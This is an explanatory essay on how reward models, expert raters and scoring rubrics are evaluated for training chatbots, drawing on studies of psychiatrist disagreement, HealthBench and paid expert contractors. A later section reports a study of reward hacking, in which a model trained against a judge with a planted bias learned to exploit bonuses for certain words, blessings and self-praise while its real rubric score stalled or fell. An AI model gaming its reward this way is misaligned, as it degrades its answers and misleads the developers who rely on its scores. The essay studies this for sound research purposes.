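For tasks without an automatic check, developers need to know whether a reward model is good enough to train on, but for years few of them tested this. Gehrmann (2025) reports in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that the 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, contains no evaluation of its reward model. Researchers now usually give the reward model sets of answers in which one is supposed to be best, and count how often it scores that one highest. This tests the reward model on existing answers, but training produces new ones that the reward model has helped to shape.

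Whether these test scores predict the quality of the trained chatbot depends heavily on the test.

| Study | Test of the reward model | How well it predicted the results of training |
|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness* (17 reward models) | An existing multilingual test | Explained less than 10% of the variance |
| The same study | The researchers' own test | Explained more than 60% of the variance |
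| *R-Align* | Whether the verdict was right | Low correlation |
| *R-Align* | Whether the reasoning behind the verdict was also sound | Correlation of up to 0.95 |

The first two rows come from *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), and the other two from *R-Align* (2026), which covers reward models that explain their verdicts. A reward model may reach the right verdict for a bad reason, such as length, that stops working once training begins, which would explain the *R-Align* result. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also reports that its own test predicts the results of training better than others do. In all three papers the researchers' own new measure did better than the alternatives, so it would be useful for other groups to repeat the comparisons.

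Malik and colleagues found that scores on their reward model test predicted success in best-of-N sampling well, but were less dependable for reinforcement learning. Training could go badly even with a high-scoring reward model if that model came from a different family than the chatbot. A developer therefore can't just pick the highest-scoring reward model.

Many of these tests also rely on judgments. Malik and colleagues used software to check whether answers followed precise instructions, and verified the mathematics by hand. For factual accuracy, they asked two language models to judge each answer, kept the answers on which both agreed, and spot-checked some of them. Two models can agree because they make the same mistake. When Gehrmann asked language models whether news summaries were faithful to the original articles, two of the most capable agreed 89 per cent of the time, but the models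 he tested matched the human labels only 70 to 74 per cent of the time. The human raters had agreed with each other in 73 per cent of cases, so when a model's answer differed from the human label, either could have been wrong.

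## Three psychiatrists rating chatbot replies about mental health

Specialists notice things in a chatbot's replies that other raters miss. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, collected replies to distressed Reddit users and looked for ones that endorsed the user's account of what had gone wrong or who was to blame. When two clinically trained raters both found an endorsement, a majority of lay raters saw it in only 60 per cent of those cases. Developers therefore have good reason to ask clinicians, but clinicians may disagree. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three certified psychiatrists rate the same 360 replies for eight qualities, and the psychiatrists agreed poorly on all eight.

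The researchers wrote the prompts, varying how severe the person's condition was and how openly the person described it. One indirect prompt about heavy drinking never mentions alcohol. The person describes an after-work routine that has become "a bit more... elaborate", hard mornings, poor performance at the office and looks from their wife. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 prompts. The psychiatrists, who had between 4 and 13 years of clinical experience, spent 90 minutes going through the rating scales and discussing practice ratings. Each then independently rated all 360 replies from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written them.

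### Intraclass correlation and alpha

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between the replies:

ICC = V_replies / (V_replies + V_raters + V_rest)

V_raters is large when some raters are stricter than others. V_rest contains everything else, from careless mistakes to considered disagreements about a particular reply. The ICC for all the ratings together was 0.27, so 73 per cent of the variance came from the psychiatrists rather than the replies. Averaging three ratings raises the ICC to 3·ICC/(1 + 2·ICC), which is about 0.53 here.

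Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreement about the same reply with the disagreement one would find between ratings picked at random:

alpha = 1 − (disagreement about the same reply) / (disagreement between random ratings)

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0.

| Quality | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three | Alpha | Mean rating by A | By B | By C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
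| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
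| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Researchers commonly call an ICC below 0.40 poor and distrust data with an alpha below 0.67. The reliability of a single psychiatrist's ratings was below both thresholds for every quality.

Jafari and colleagues write that when one rater scored high on boundaries, others systematically scored low, but alpha can be negative without the psychiatrists ranking the replies in opposite orders. Suppose one rater gives every reply a 4 and another gives every reply a 2. They differ on every reply, while two ratings picked at random differ only half the time, so alpha is 1 − 1/0.5 = −1, even though neither rater has scored any reply above another. The ICC for boundaries was low but clearly above zero, which means that the psychiatrists had a weak tendency to favour the same replies.

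The psychiatrists disagreed more on some of the most dangerous topics. On average, a rating differed from the mean of the three by 0.60 points for replies about suicidal thoughts or hallucinations, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. Jafari and colleagues suggest that psychiatrists tolerate different amounts of risk and disagree about how directive a chatbot should be. The gap between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but 0.14 points is small on a five-point scale. The researchers also compared one of the highest of ten topics with the lowest, which makes a chance difference look more significant than it is.

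### A score of 2 for 92 per cent of replies

The boundaries scale covers how clearly a reply explains the chatbot's limits and recommends professional help. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 replies (92 per cent) a 2, while Psychiatrist A used 3, 4 and 5. Jafari and colleagues take the fact that C gave a 2 to 96 per cent of the replies A had given a 4 as evidence of fundamentally different standards. But that percentage would have been about as high however A had rated the replies, because C gave nearly all of them a 2.

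In an interview afterwards, C said that a reply earned a high grade only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The wording of the scale explains at least part of this disagreement, which Jafari and colleagues call an irreducible conflict of values. The description of a 2 was "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and the higher scores called for a disclaimer or a statement of the chatbot's role. No score described a reply that lacked a disclaimer but didn't overstep. C apparently went by the first half of the description of a 2 and A by the second.

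Splitting the scale into two questions might have removed much of the difference. Psychiatrists could probably agree on whether a reply mentions that it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional care, even if they disagreed about how much a disclaimer matters.

C's strictness also accounts for much of the low ICC. The three psychiatrists' average scores for boundaries have a variance of 0.82. Based on how often they used each score, A's ratings had a variance of about 0.5 and C's about 0.2. If 0.4 was typical, an ICC of 0.087 implies that V_replies is 0.087 × (0.82 + 0.4), or about 0.11. Without the differences in strictness, the ICC would be 0.11/0.4, or about 0.27. That is still poor, so the psychiatrists also disagreed about which replies were better, but the ICC for boundaries would no longer stand out from those for the other qualities.

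### Principle or error?

The interviews showed that the three psychiatrists had different clinical outlooks. Psychiatrist A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally passed replies that avoided harm. B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and worried that a safe reply could be "so cold or generic" that the person closes the chat. C stressed that a reply might suit one cultural community and be wrong for another.

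Jafari and colleagues conclude from this that the psychiatrists disagreed on principle rather than by mistake, and they doubt that more training or discussion would help. C's ratings fit this account less well than they suggest. A 5 on their harm scales means no foreseeable harm, so C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 make C the least worried of the three. They take these high scores to mean that C saw the replies as the most dangerous. C may have found the replies harmless but inadequate, which would be a coherent view, or may have read the scale backwards by mistake.

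The interviews also took place after the ratings, and people can be wrong about how they reached a judgment, as Hoffman found when he compared judges' stated weights with the fitted ones. Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so nobody knows how much of V_rest is settled opinion and how much would change if the same psychiatrist rated the reply again a week later. Repeating a few replies, as Dhami and Ayton did with some of their bail cases, would have given an estimate.

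Other raters have agreed much better on similar material. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, simulated 90 conversations between chatbots and users at different levels of suicide risk, and three clinicians rated each one, with an alpha of 0.77. The clinicians used a form with 30 specific items, and fixed rules turned their answers into ratings on five dimensions, including whether the chatbot kept to the limits of an AI. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters reached an ICC of 0.82 on how far a chatbot had recognised the user's problem, but only 0.51 to 0.62 on three other outcomes. In *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support* (2026), three clinicians gave the same rating 96 per cent of the time on whether a reply was adequate, but that figure is not corrected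 for chance agreement and would be high if nearly all the replies were adequate.

Bentley's result is the most relevant, but it also has weaknesses. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that ran the study, and some of the agreement was automatic, because a conversation with no sign of risk scored "not relevant" on the remaining dimensions. A detailed form also settles some of the questions that divided Jafari's psychiatrists, such as whether a chatbot must mention that it is an AI. The people who wrote the form have already decided how much the chatbot's behavior matters, so the clinicians need to agree only on what it did.

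Much of the disagreement that a better rating form can't remove is about facts. B's worry about cold replies and A's concern that false reassurance could delay treatment for years are both predictions about how people will react. Researchers could randomly choose which users see disclaimers and test whether the disclaimers put them off. If A and C accepted the results and still weighed the harms differently, they would be disagreeing about values. Jafari's study can't separate factual disagreements from disagreements about values, because it has no patients. It covers three psychiatrists trained in the United States rating single replies to invented prompts, and it measures reliability, not validity. If two psychiatrists' ratings correlate at 0.27, the formula for pairs of judges shows that both could have a validity as high as 0.80, or both could have none.

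### Predictions of violence and suicide

Psychiatrists can hold reasonable-sounding beliefs that are false. In Werner and colleagues' *Psychiatrists' judgments of dangerousness in patients on an acute care unit* (1984), 15 psychiatrists wrongly associated suspiciousness with violence. They also relied on hostility, agitation and previous assaults, and Armstrong reports that hostility and previous assaults did predict violence. The psychiatrists' ratings alone couldn't have shown which cues were predictive.

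Results elsewhere are mixed. In *Correlates of accuracy in the assessment of psychiatric inpatients' risk of violence*, physicians estimated the risk of violence for 226 patients on admission. They correctly identified 67 per cent of those who became aggressive and 69 per cent of those who did not, which is better than guessing. The two psychiatrists in *Psychiatrists' Accuracy in Predicting Violent Behavior on an Inpatient Unit* (1988) had some success predicting threats among 47 new patients but none predicting battery or suicidal behaviour.

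Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis as evidence that clinical judgment of suicide risk is only marginally better than chance. But that paper, *Meta-Analysis of Longitudinal Cohort Studies of Suicide Risk Assessment among Psychiatric Patients* (Large, Kaneson and colleagues, 2016), pooled studies of risk scales and statistical models, not clinicians' own judgments. Over about five years, 5.5 per cent of the patients in the high-risk groups died by suicide, compared with 0.9 per cent of the others.

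*Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* (Corke, Mullin and colleagues, 2021) provides better evidence on clinicians. It included ten samples in which clinicians had judged the risk of suicide. The odds of suicide were 4.7 times as high for patients the clinicians considered high-risk as for other patients, though the true figure could plausibly be from 2 to 11. Across all prediction methods, the odds ratio was 7.7.

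Self-harm is more common than suicide and therefore easier to study. In *Accuracy of Clinician Predictions of Future Self-Harm*, Woodford, Spittal and colleagues combined 22,499 predictions that clinicians made without using a scale. Of the patients the clinicians called high-risk, 22 per cent later harmed themselves, compared with 11 per cent of those they called low-risk. The clinicians identified only 31 per cent of the patients who later harmed themselves. Extra care for high-risk patients may have prevented some of the harm, which would make the clinicians look less accurate than they were. Woodford and colleagues still considered the predictions too inaccurate to be clinically useful.

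Some of this is due to a low R_e. According to *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, algorithms also classify more than half of the people who later harm themselves or die by suicide as low-risk. But clinicians could have done better with available information. In *Prediction of Suicide Attempts*, a study of 1,818 emergency patients, clinicians' assessments had an AUC of 0.60 for attempts over the next six months, while a model using patients' answers to questions reached 0.77.

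These studies don't show that psychiatrists rate chatbot replies badly, because predicting suicide is a different task. But two of Jafari's eight scales involved a similar kind of forecast. The psychiatrists had to predict how likely a user was to act on harmful content and how bad the result would be. They had only a single message from an invented person, and couldn't ask questions as an emergency doctor can.

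### What a reward model would learn from the average

Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging the psychiatrists' ratings produces a compromise that matches no psychiatrist's actual view, but they did not train a chatbot on the ratings. For the ratings of boundaries, the result of training would depend on how the developer used the average.

Only differences between scores matter for a reward model. Since C gave almost every reply a 2, C's ratings lower nearly all the averages by a similar amount, and A and B decide which replies rank higher. C could have much more influence once training starts. Suppose C would give a 5 to any reply that reminds the user they are talking to an AI, and A and B don't mind the reminder. Adding that one sentence then raises the average by a full point. If the reward model has learned this from the few replies that C rated above 2, a strongly trained chatbot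 will add the sentence almost every time. The chatbot would then meet C's standard rather than a midpoint between C's and A's. If A and B together marked the reminder down by more than the three points C added, training would remove it instead.

Differences in strictness also distort the ranking of replies when raters divide the replies among themselves. A's scores on boundaries averaged 1.7 points higher than C's, so a poor reply rated by A would often score higher than a good one rated by C. Developers can avoid this by having the same person compare both replies, or by subtracting each rater's average from that rater's scores.

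Training on experts' standards can raise experts' ratings. In *TherapyGym* (2026), researchers trained a chatbot to score well on a scale for rating therapy sessions. An outside clinician, who did not know which version was which, gave the trained chatbot an average of 0.69 and the original 0.19. The comparison used one clinician and 20 sessions, and a higher score for technique doesn't establish that patients would get better.

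### Keeping experts' ratings separate

Jafari and colleagues want developers to ask experts about their clinical outlook before they start rating, and to label the ratings by outlook instead of averaging them. A crisis line could then give more weight to experts whose outlook suits its work. They also propose that the chatbot act more cautiously, or pass the conversation to a person, where experts disagree most. This makes sense whether the disagreement comes from values or mistakes, because in either case nobody has established that the reply is safe.

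Treating every outlook as equally valid is harder to justify. If half of Werner's psychiatrists had relied on suspiciousness and half had not, a developer who preserved both outlooks would have given a false belief the same standing as a true one. Storing each expert's ratings separately is still useful in practice because, if outcomes become available later, the developer can find out whose ratings predicted them, which can't be done with only the averages.

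That check requires ratings and outcomes for the same conversations, and research from 2026 usually has only one or the other. For *SAFE-Teen* (2026), which evaluates chatbots' conversations with adolescents, the researchers recruited seven of their twelve clinicians based on a licence, experience, an interview and a paid trial of writing and reviewing scenarios. None of these criteria shows whether a clinician can tell which replies help teenagers. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) even uses the term "criterion validity" for agreement with an expert's judgment.

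Other researchers have followed the users. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) compared people who talked to a chatbot with a control group and contacted them again after seven days. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) tracked users of the mental health chatbot Ash for four weeks and related changes in their daily functioning to how much they used it.

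Clinicians could rate the conversations from such a study without knowing how the users fared, and researchers could then calculate each clinician's validity. The study would have to be large. If a clinician's ratings correlated 0.1 with users' improvement, researchers would need about 800 users for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. A chatbot may also reply differently to people in worse condition, so researchers would learn more by randomly assigning users to replies that the clinicians disagree about.

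## Paid experts and scoring rubrics in AI training since 2025

Jafari's psychiatrists rated chatbot replies for a research paper, but AI developers now buy expert judgments in bulk from companies such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI. Mercor began in 2023 as a hiring platform that matched technology companies with software engineers abroad. It changed its business after AI developers kept asking for specialists to produce training data. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026), who runs Mercor, announced that the company had raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation.

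The journalist Josh Dzieza explained the demand for paid experts in a March 2026 feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, which 凤凰网 published in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). A computer can check whether a program runs, but no objective test can show whether a financial analysis is good, so AI companies have spent billions of dollars paying professionals to write down what good work in their field looks like.

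### Prompts, ideal answers and "stumpers"

According to Dzieza, Surge AI says its experts include lawyers who argue before the US Supreme Court, and Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees. Recruiters also look for chefs, archivists, police captains and specialists in North American teenage humour.

Mercor's figures for its workforce vary widely. Foody wrote in November 2026 that more than five million experts in its network were "getting paid". Two months earlier, the Swedish site Dagens PS had quoted him telling Fast Company that the network had over 100,000 experts, and Dzieza reported that about 30,000 worked in a typical week. Dagens PS also reported that Mercor paid an average of $111 an hour and a total of over $4 million a day. At that rate, $4 million would cover about 36,000 hours of work a day, or roughly eight hours a week for each of 30,000 people. The five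 million may include everyone who has signed up.

Dzieza interviewed more than 30 contractors. Some write questions that a user might ask, along with an ideal answer and a rubric (a list of criteria for scoring other answers). Others grade rubrics, use them to grade chatbots' answers, or write out the reasoning that leads to an ideal answer. Teams of lawyers or bankers invent companies, complete with emails and financial forecasts, in which AI agents can practise office work.

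Some developers want rubrics only for tasks their model can't yet do, so contractors have to write "stumpers", requests that make the model fail. Collecting only failures increases the share of questions on which the expert is wrong. Suppose a model answers 90 per cent of an expert's questions correctly, the expert answers 5 per cent incorrectly, and the two never make the same mistake. The expert keeps only the questions on which they disagree. These are the 5 per cent of the original questions that the expert got wrong and the 9.5 per cent that only the model got wrong, so the expert is wrong on about a third of the questions kept (5/14.5). If the model's accuracy improves to 98 per cent, that share rises to 72 per cent. Reviewers may catch some of these mistakes, but they will find it harder as the questions get more specialised.

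Experts can also misjudge how hard a problem will be for a model. Dagens PS reports that Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester, writes problems for Surge AI that he is convinced no model will solve within two years. When he gives one to the latest version of ChatGPT, he gets the answer in half an hour.

### What the companies check

Mercor's job advert *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* requires a résumé, a three-minute conversation with an AI interviewer and a short paid assessment. A contractor whom Dzieza calls Katya also had to agree to a background check and install monitoring software. According to Bianet, AI interviewers in this industry assess applicants' technical knowledge, but also count their "ums" and measure how fast they speak. Once contractors are hired, the software records their working time, and other contractors review their work.

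Mercor says it accepts only 1 to 2 per cent of applicants, according to Bianet. How much this selectivity helps depends on how well the interview predicts the quality of people's later judgments. If the correlation between the two is r, and both follow a bell curve, the applicants with the top 2 per cent of interview scores will on average be 2.4·r standard deviations better than the typical applicant. An r of 0.5 would give a large improvement of 1.2 standard deviations, but the r of about 0.06 for the three job interviewers in Armstrong's review would give only 0.15.

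None of these accounts describes comparing contractors' judgments with later outcomes. The companies may do so privately, but the checks they describe cover applicants' backgrounds, their performance in an interview or short test, how long they work and whether reviewers approve.

Contractors also have little chance to learn from outcomes. Katya didn't know whose AI she was training or what the project was for, and the managers called their customer only "the client". Projects can end within days. Fowler, a screenwriter, was on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026 and lost her place on every one, according to her account excerpted in Longreads. Mercor replied that it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change". People who leave a project this quickly are unlikely to find out whether their rubrics improved a chatbot, so they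 miss the feedback that Kahneman and Klein considered necessary for skilled intuition.

### Contractors who asked a chatbot

The most direct evidence of a failure comes from Mercor itself, whose spokeswoman said some contractors had been caught using AI to critique AI. Katherine Bindley reported this in the Wall Street Journal in January 2026, in an article that Mint republished. The article doesn't give the number caught. According to Bindley, contractors must install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI this way.

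A retail specialist told Dzieza that her managers had cut the time for each task from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her question so that they couldn't answer it. Then she asked another chatbot whether the result sounded like AI, and had it rewrite the question if it did. The data companies told Dzieza that they strictly forbid using AI and need the software to prevent cheating and record hours accurately. But another contractor regularly switched it off and worked unpaid to appear faster, so the recorded hours aren't always accurate.

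Accusations of cheating can also be wrong. Dagens PS, again citing Fast Company, mentions a worker who denied cheating after losing an account with $3,000 of unpaid work. It's unclear whether the worker had cheated.

Undetected use of AI harms the training data more than ordinary carelessness does, because contractors who consult the same chatbot share its errors. Averaging their judgments won't remove those errors, and checking whether the contractors agree won't reveal them. If the chatbot is also the model being trained, the developer pays expert rates for the model's evaluations of its own answers.

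Pressure and confusion can lower the quality of honest work too. A communications specialist told Bianet that her client had sharply reduced the time for each task and kept changing the rubrics. Grades from before and after a rubric change don't measure the same thing, even if every contractor followed the instructions.

### From a rubric to a reward

A scoring rubric works much like Holden's scorecard for corn, except that a language model usually does the judging:

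1. An expert writes a task and a list of criteria, each worth a number of points. Faults can have negative points.
2. The chatbot in training writes several answers.
3. Another language model, the judge, decides which criteria each answer meets.
4. Software adds up the points and divides them by the maximum.
5. Training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

In the notation of Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, the score is

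score = Σ pᵢ·mᵢ / P⁺

where pᵢ is the number of points for a criterion, mᵢ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not, and P⁺ is the total of all positive points. A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compares each answer with the others the chatbot wrote for the same task:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

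Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a lawyer writes a rubric for a question about how long a client has to appeal a court decision. The deadline is 21 days. Answer A says 28 days but is otherwise excellent, while answer B gives the right deadline but leaves out some useful details.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
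|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct deadline | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Explains how to file the appeal | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Lists the documents needed | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Mentions the fee and who can avoid paying it | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Suggests a source of free legal advice | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Uses plain language | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Score | 20 | 75% | 55% |

A client who relies on answer A and files on day 25 loses her right to appeal. If the chatbot wrote only these two answers, A would have an advantage of +1 and B of −1, so training would favour A, the wrong answer. This would happen even though the judge made no mistake and the lawyer gave the deadline more points than anything else.

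The other points can compensate for the wrong deadline. In this example, B would win only if the deadline were worth more than 9 points. The deadline would have to be worth more than the other 15 points combined to ensure that no answer with the wrong deadline could beat one with the right deadline. A large penalty for a wrong deadline would also work. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, uses a threshold instead of HealthBench's compensatory scoring.

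The lawyer could have noticed the problem without data on appeals if someone had shown her both answers, because she would surely have preferred answer B. Developers can therefore check a rubric by comparing its scores with the same expert's overall preferences, although this tests only whether the rubric matches the expert.

### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) is a set of 5,000 health conversations with scoring criteria that physicians wrote. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it, and it covers seven themes and five aspects of quality. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grades the answers. Other researchers use HealthBench to train models, so its criteria can serve as a reward as well as a test.

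To check the grading, OpenAI collected 60,896 judgments from physicians on whether an answer met a particular criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that physicians disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases. Most cases had two physicians, so they agreed about 77.5 per cent of the time. But the physicians marked criteria as met 77 per cent of the time, and two people who did so at random would agree in 0.77² + 0.23², or about 65 per cent, of cases. Corrected for chance, the agreement is

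(0.775 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.36

which is modest for yes-or-no questions about a specific criterion. On OpenAI's own measure, agreement between physicians ranged from 55 to 75 per cent, and agreement between GPT-4.1 and physicians fell in the same range.

Differences in strictness accounted for much of the disagreement about boundaries among Jafari's psychiatrists but hardly mattered here. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 2.4 per cent of the variance in the marks to the physician, 15.8 per cent to the criterion and the remaining 81.8 per cent to the particular case. The last figure includes real differences between answers as well as disagreement, because their model has no separate term for those differences. For pairs of yes-or-no marks, the variance within a pair is half the rate of disagreement, which here is 0.11 out of a total variance of 0.18. Disagreement therefore makes up about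 60 per cent of the variance, and about 20 per cent comes from differences between answers that physicians agreed on.

Some of the disagreement may be avoidable. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, whereas genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. But these factors explained only about 3 per cent of the variance in disagreement, so clearer questions might not help much.

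Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, make a more basic criticism, which is that HealthBench contains no ground truth beyond clinicians' opinions. They looked at 5,105 cases in which GPT-4.1 and two clinicians had judged whether an answer was factually accurate. All three agreed in 66 per cent of cases. Even if they were right every time they agreed, the data are compatible with very different accuracies:

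| If, in the remaining cases, GPT-4.1 was | Accuracy of GPT-4.1 | Accuracy of the clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| always right | 100% | 79% |
| always wrong | 66% | 88% |

The truth is probably somewhere in between, but we can't tell where from the clinicians' marks. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other. This is useful for anyone who wants a cheaper replacement for a physician grader, but it isn't evidence that either the model or the physicians grade accurately.

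Researchers disagree about whether medical guidelines would be a better standard. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because its criteria have no formal link to medical evidence and nobody has explained why one criterion is worth more than another. It derives its own criteria from guidelines. Kaul and Khurshid examined HealthBench Professional, a later version for conversations with clinicians, and found that about 86 per cent of the criteria on clinical facts or decisions were already grounded in guidelines or similar documents. They see this as a weakness, since studies estimate that doctors follow guidelines only about 55 to 60 per cent of the time, and sometimes have good reasons not to.

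In one case, an 87-year-old woman with heart failure had swollen feet. An AI service that relied on guidelines recommended more of her diuretic, a drug that removes fluid. Her physician saw that another of her drugs was causing the swelling, replaced that drug and reduced the diuretic, and she improved. A rubric criterion that rewards following the guideline would have penalised this physician. However, one case is little evidence of how often guidelines mislead, and many guidelines draw on clinical trials, which measure outcomes. For a rubric author without outcome data, a good guideline is probably a safer source than unaided opinion.

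The wording of criteria also affects scores. Dixit and Hosseini studied HealthBench Professional's 1,135 criteria, some of which give full points for meeting "at least one of" several requirements or require "all of" them. They split these into separate items and had the same judge grade the same answers again. As expected, splitting the "at least one" criteria lowered scores, by as much as 15.9 points in the conversations affected, and splitting the "all" criteria raised them, by as much as 18.9. The ranking of six models didn't change, which is reassuring for people who use the benchmark to compare models. Training could still be affected, because GRPO compares different answers by the same model, and even small changes in scores could reverse their order. Dixit and Hosseini didn't test this, and they point out that only clinicians can decide which version of the criteria is better.

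*MDIA* (2026) adds that a company that sells models has a conflict of interest when it also issues the benchmark. It recommends treating scores on such a benchmark as technical evidence, not as a substitute for clinical trials or outcome studies.

### Training against a judge with a planted bias

A model trained on a rubric can learn to please the judge without giving better answers, which researchers call reward hacking. This is hard to detect, because developers usually see only the judge's score. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got round the problem by planting a known bias in the judge. The reward was

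reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer has the favoured feature, otherwise 0)

The favoured feature was certain words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, or praise of the answer itself. The researchers tried each one on HealthBench and on a set of instruction-following tasks, for eight training runs with a small model. In six of them, the model learned to exploit the bias, and the reward kept rising while the rubric score stopped improving or fell.

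| Reward used in training on HealthBench | HealthBench score afterwards |
|---|---|
| No training | 42.8 |
| Rubric score only | 47.4 |
| With a bonus for certain words | 44.4 |
| With a bonus for blessings | 43.2 |
| With a bonus for self-praise | 36.1 |

Training on the rubric score alone improved the model. Adding bonuses for words and blessings removed most of that improvement, and adding the bonus for self-praise made the model worse than it was before training.

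The model began to exploit a bias sooner when the favoured feature already tended to occur in good answers. On HealthBench, it began to exploit the bias towards blessings after 68 training steps and the bias towards certain words after 91. It took 460 steps to begin exploiting the bias towards self-praise, which was more common in poor answers. A model could therefore exploit a real judge's preference for long answers early in training, since good answers are often long.

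The study shows that a model can find a bias in its judge, but not how often this happens in practice, because the researchers chose the biases and made the bonus large. They also measured quality by another judgment rather than by patient outcomes. The "clean" score came from a language model applying the rubric, with whatever biases that model already had.

### A rubric tested against known answers

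*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) tested a rubric on a task with correct answers. The researchers, who work at the investment company Vanguard, trained a model to rewrite users' questions as search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewritten questions and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four criteria: keeping the user's intention (35 per cent of the score), keeping names and other key details (25 per cent), being specific (25 per cent) and being well formed (15 per cent). Before training, they checked the rubric scores against expert grades they had held back.

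They then combined the rubric score with a search score, which depended mainly on how many of the passages found contained the correct answer and how high those passages ranked. The test used about 9,000 general-knowledge questions, none specific to finance.

| Method | Questions with a correct answer in the top three passages |
|---|---|
| Original question, not rewritten | 71.9% |
| Trained on whether the search succeeded or failed | 68.0% |
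| Trained on the graded search score | 71.9% |
| Trained on the search score and the rubric | 73.6% to 74.0% |

Bansal and colleagues report an improvement of up to 6 per cent over training on simple success or failure, but that training did worse than leaving the question unchanged. The improvement over the original question was about 2 percentage points. It was nearly the same for all three weights they gave the rubric, so it didn't depend on choosing exactly the right weight.

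A rubric can give partial credit, which is useful because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that all have the same score. If a model succeeds 10 per cent of the time and writes eight answers, all eight will fail in 0.9⁸, or 43 per cent, of groups. The researchers found that scores varied within only 6.5 per cent of groups under a success-or-failure reward, compared with about 44 per cent when they added the search score and the rubric. But the graded search score alone gave 41 per cent, and its results were no better than those from the original questions. The content of the experts' criteria therefore seems to have mattered, as well as the finer scale.

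This is better evidence for rubrics than agreement with an expert would be, because the final test was whether the search had found a correct answer. But the training reward included a search score based on the correct answers, and the researchers didn't report training on the rubric alone, which is all a developer would have where nobody knows the answers. Bansal and colleagues themselves warn that a small group's blind spots can spread through the trained model, and that agreement with other grades from the same experts isn't evidence of safety.

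### Testing one criterion at a time

The best argument for rubrics is that they make an expert's policy explicit. A choice between two answers shows only which one the expert preferred, so an analyst has to infer the reasons, as Goldberg did with his regressions. Bansal and colleagues note that with a rubric, a developer can trace a low score to a specific criterion.

Researchers can test each criterion in a rubric separately, as the Minnesota experiment station did with items on the corn scorecard. Some criteria can be checked without new data. For example, anyone can look up whether an appeal deadline is 21 days. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) links clinical judgments to explicit evidence that others can verify. If outcomes become available later, developers can keep the judge's marks on each criterion and change only how many points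 each criterion is worth.

However, most criteria in a rubric may apply to only one task. HealthBench Professional has 1,135 criteria for 525 conversations, or about two each, and nobody can calculate from a single conversation how well a criterion predicts outcomes. The physicians' judgments that OpenAI collected for HealthBench are more suitable for this calculation, because they cover 34 criteria that recur across thousands of cases. A developer could test a recurring criterion, such as whether a chatbot refers emergencies appropriately, by comparing how users fared after replies that met it and after replies that didn't, but HealthBench has no record of how users fared.

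## Scoring experts on questions with known answers

When nobody can check an expert's answer to a question, an analyst can ask the same expert other questions from the same field and check those answers. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method based on this idea in the late 1980s and called it the classical model. Analysts have since used it to estimate how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels, how safe nuclear plants are and what a volcano on Montserrat might do next.

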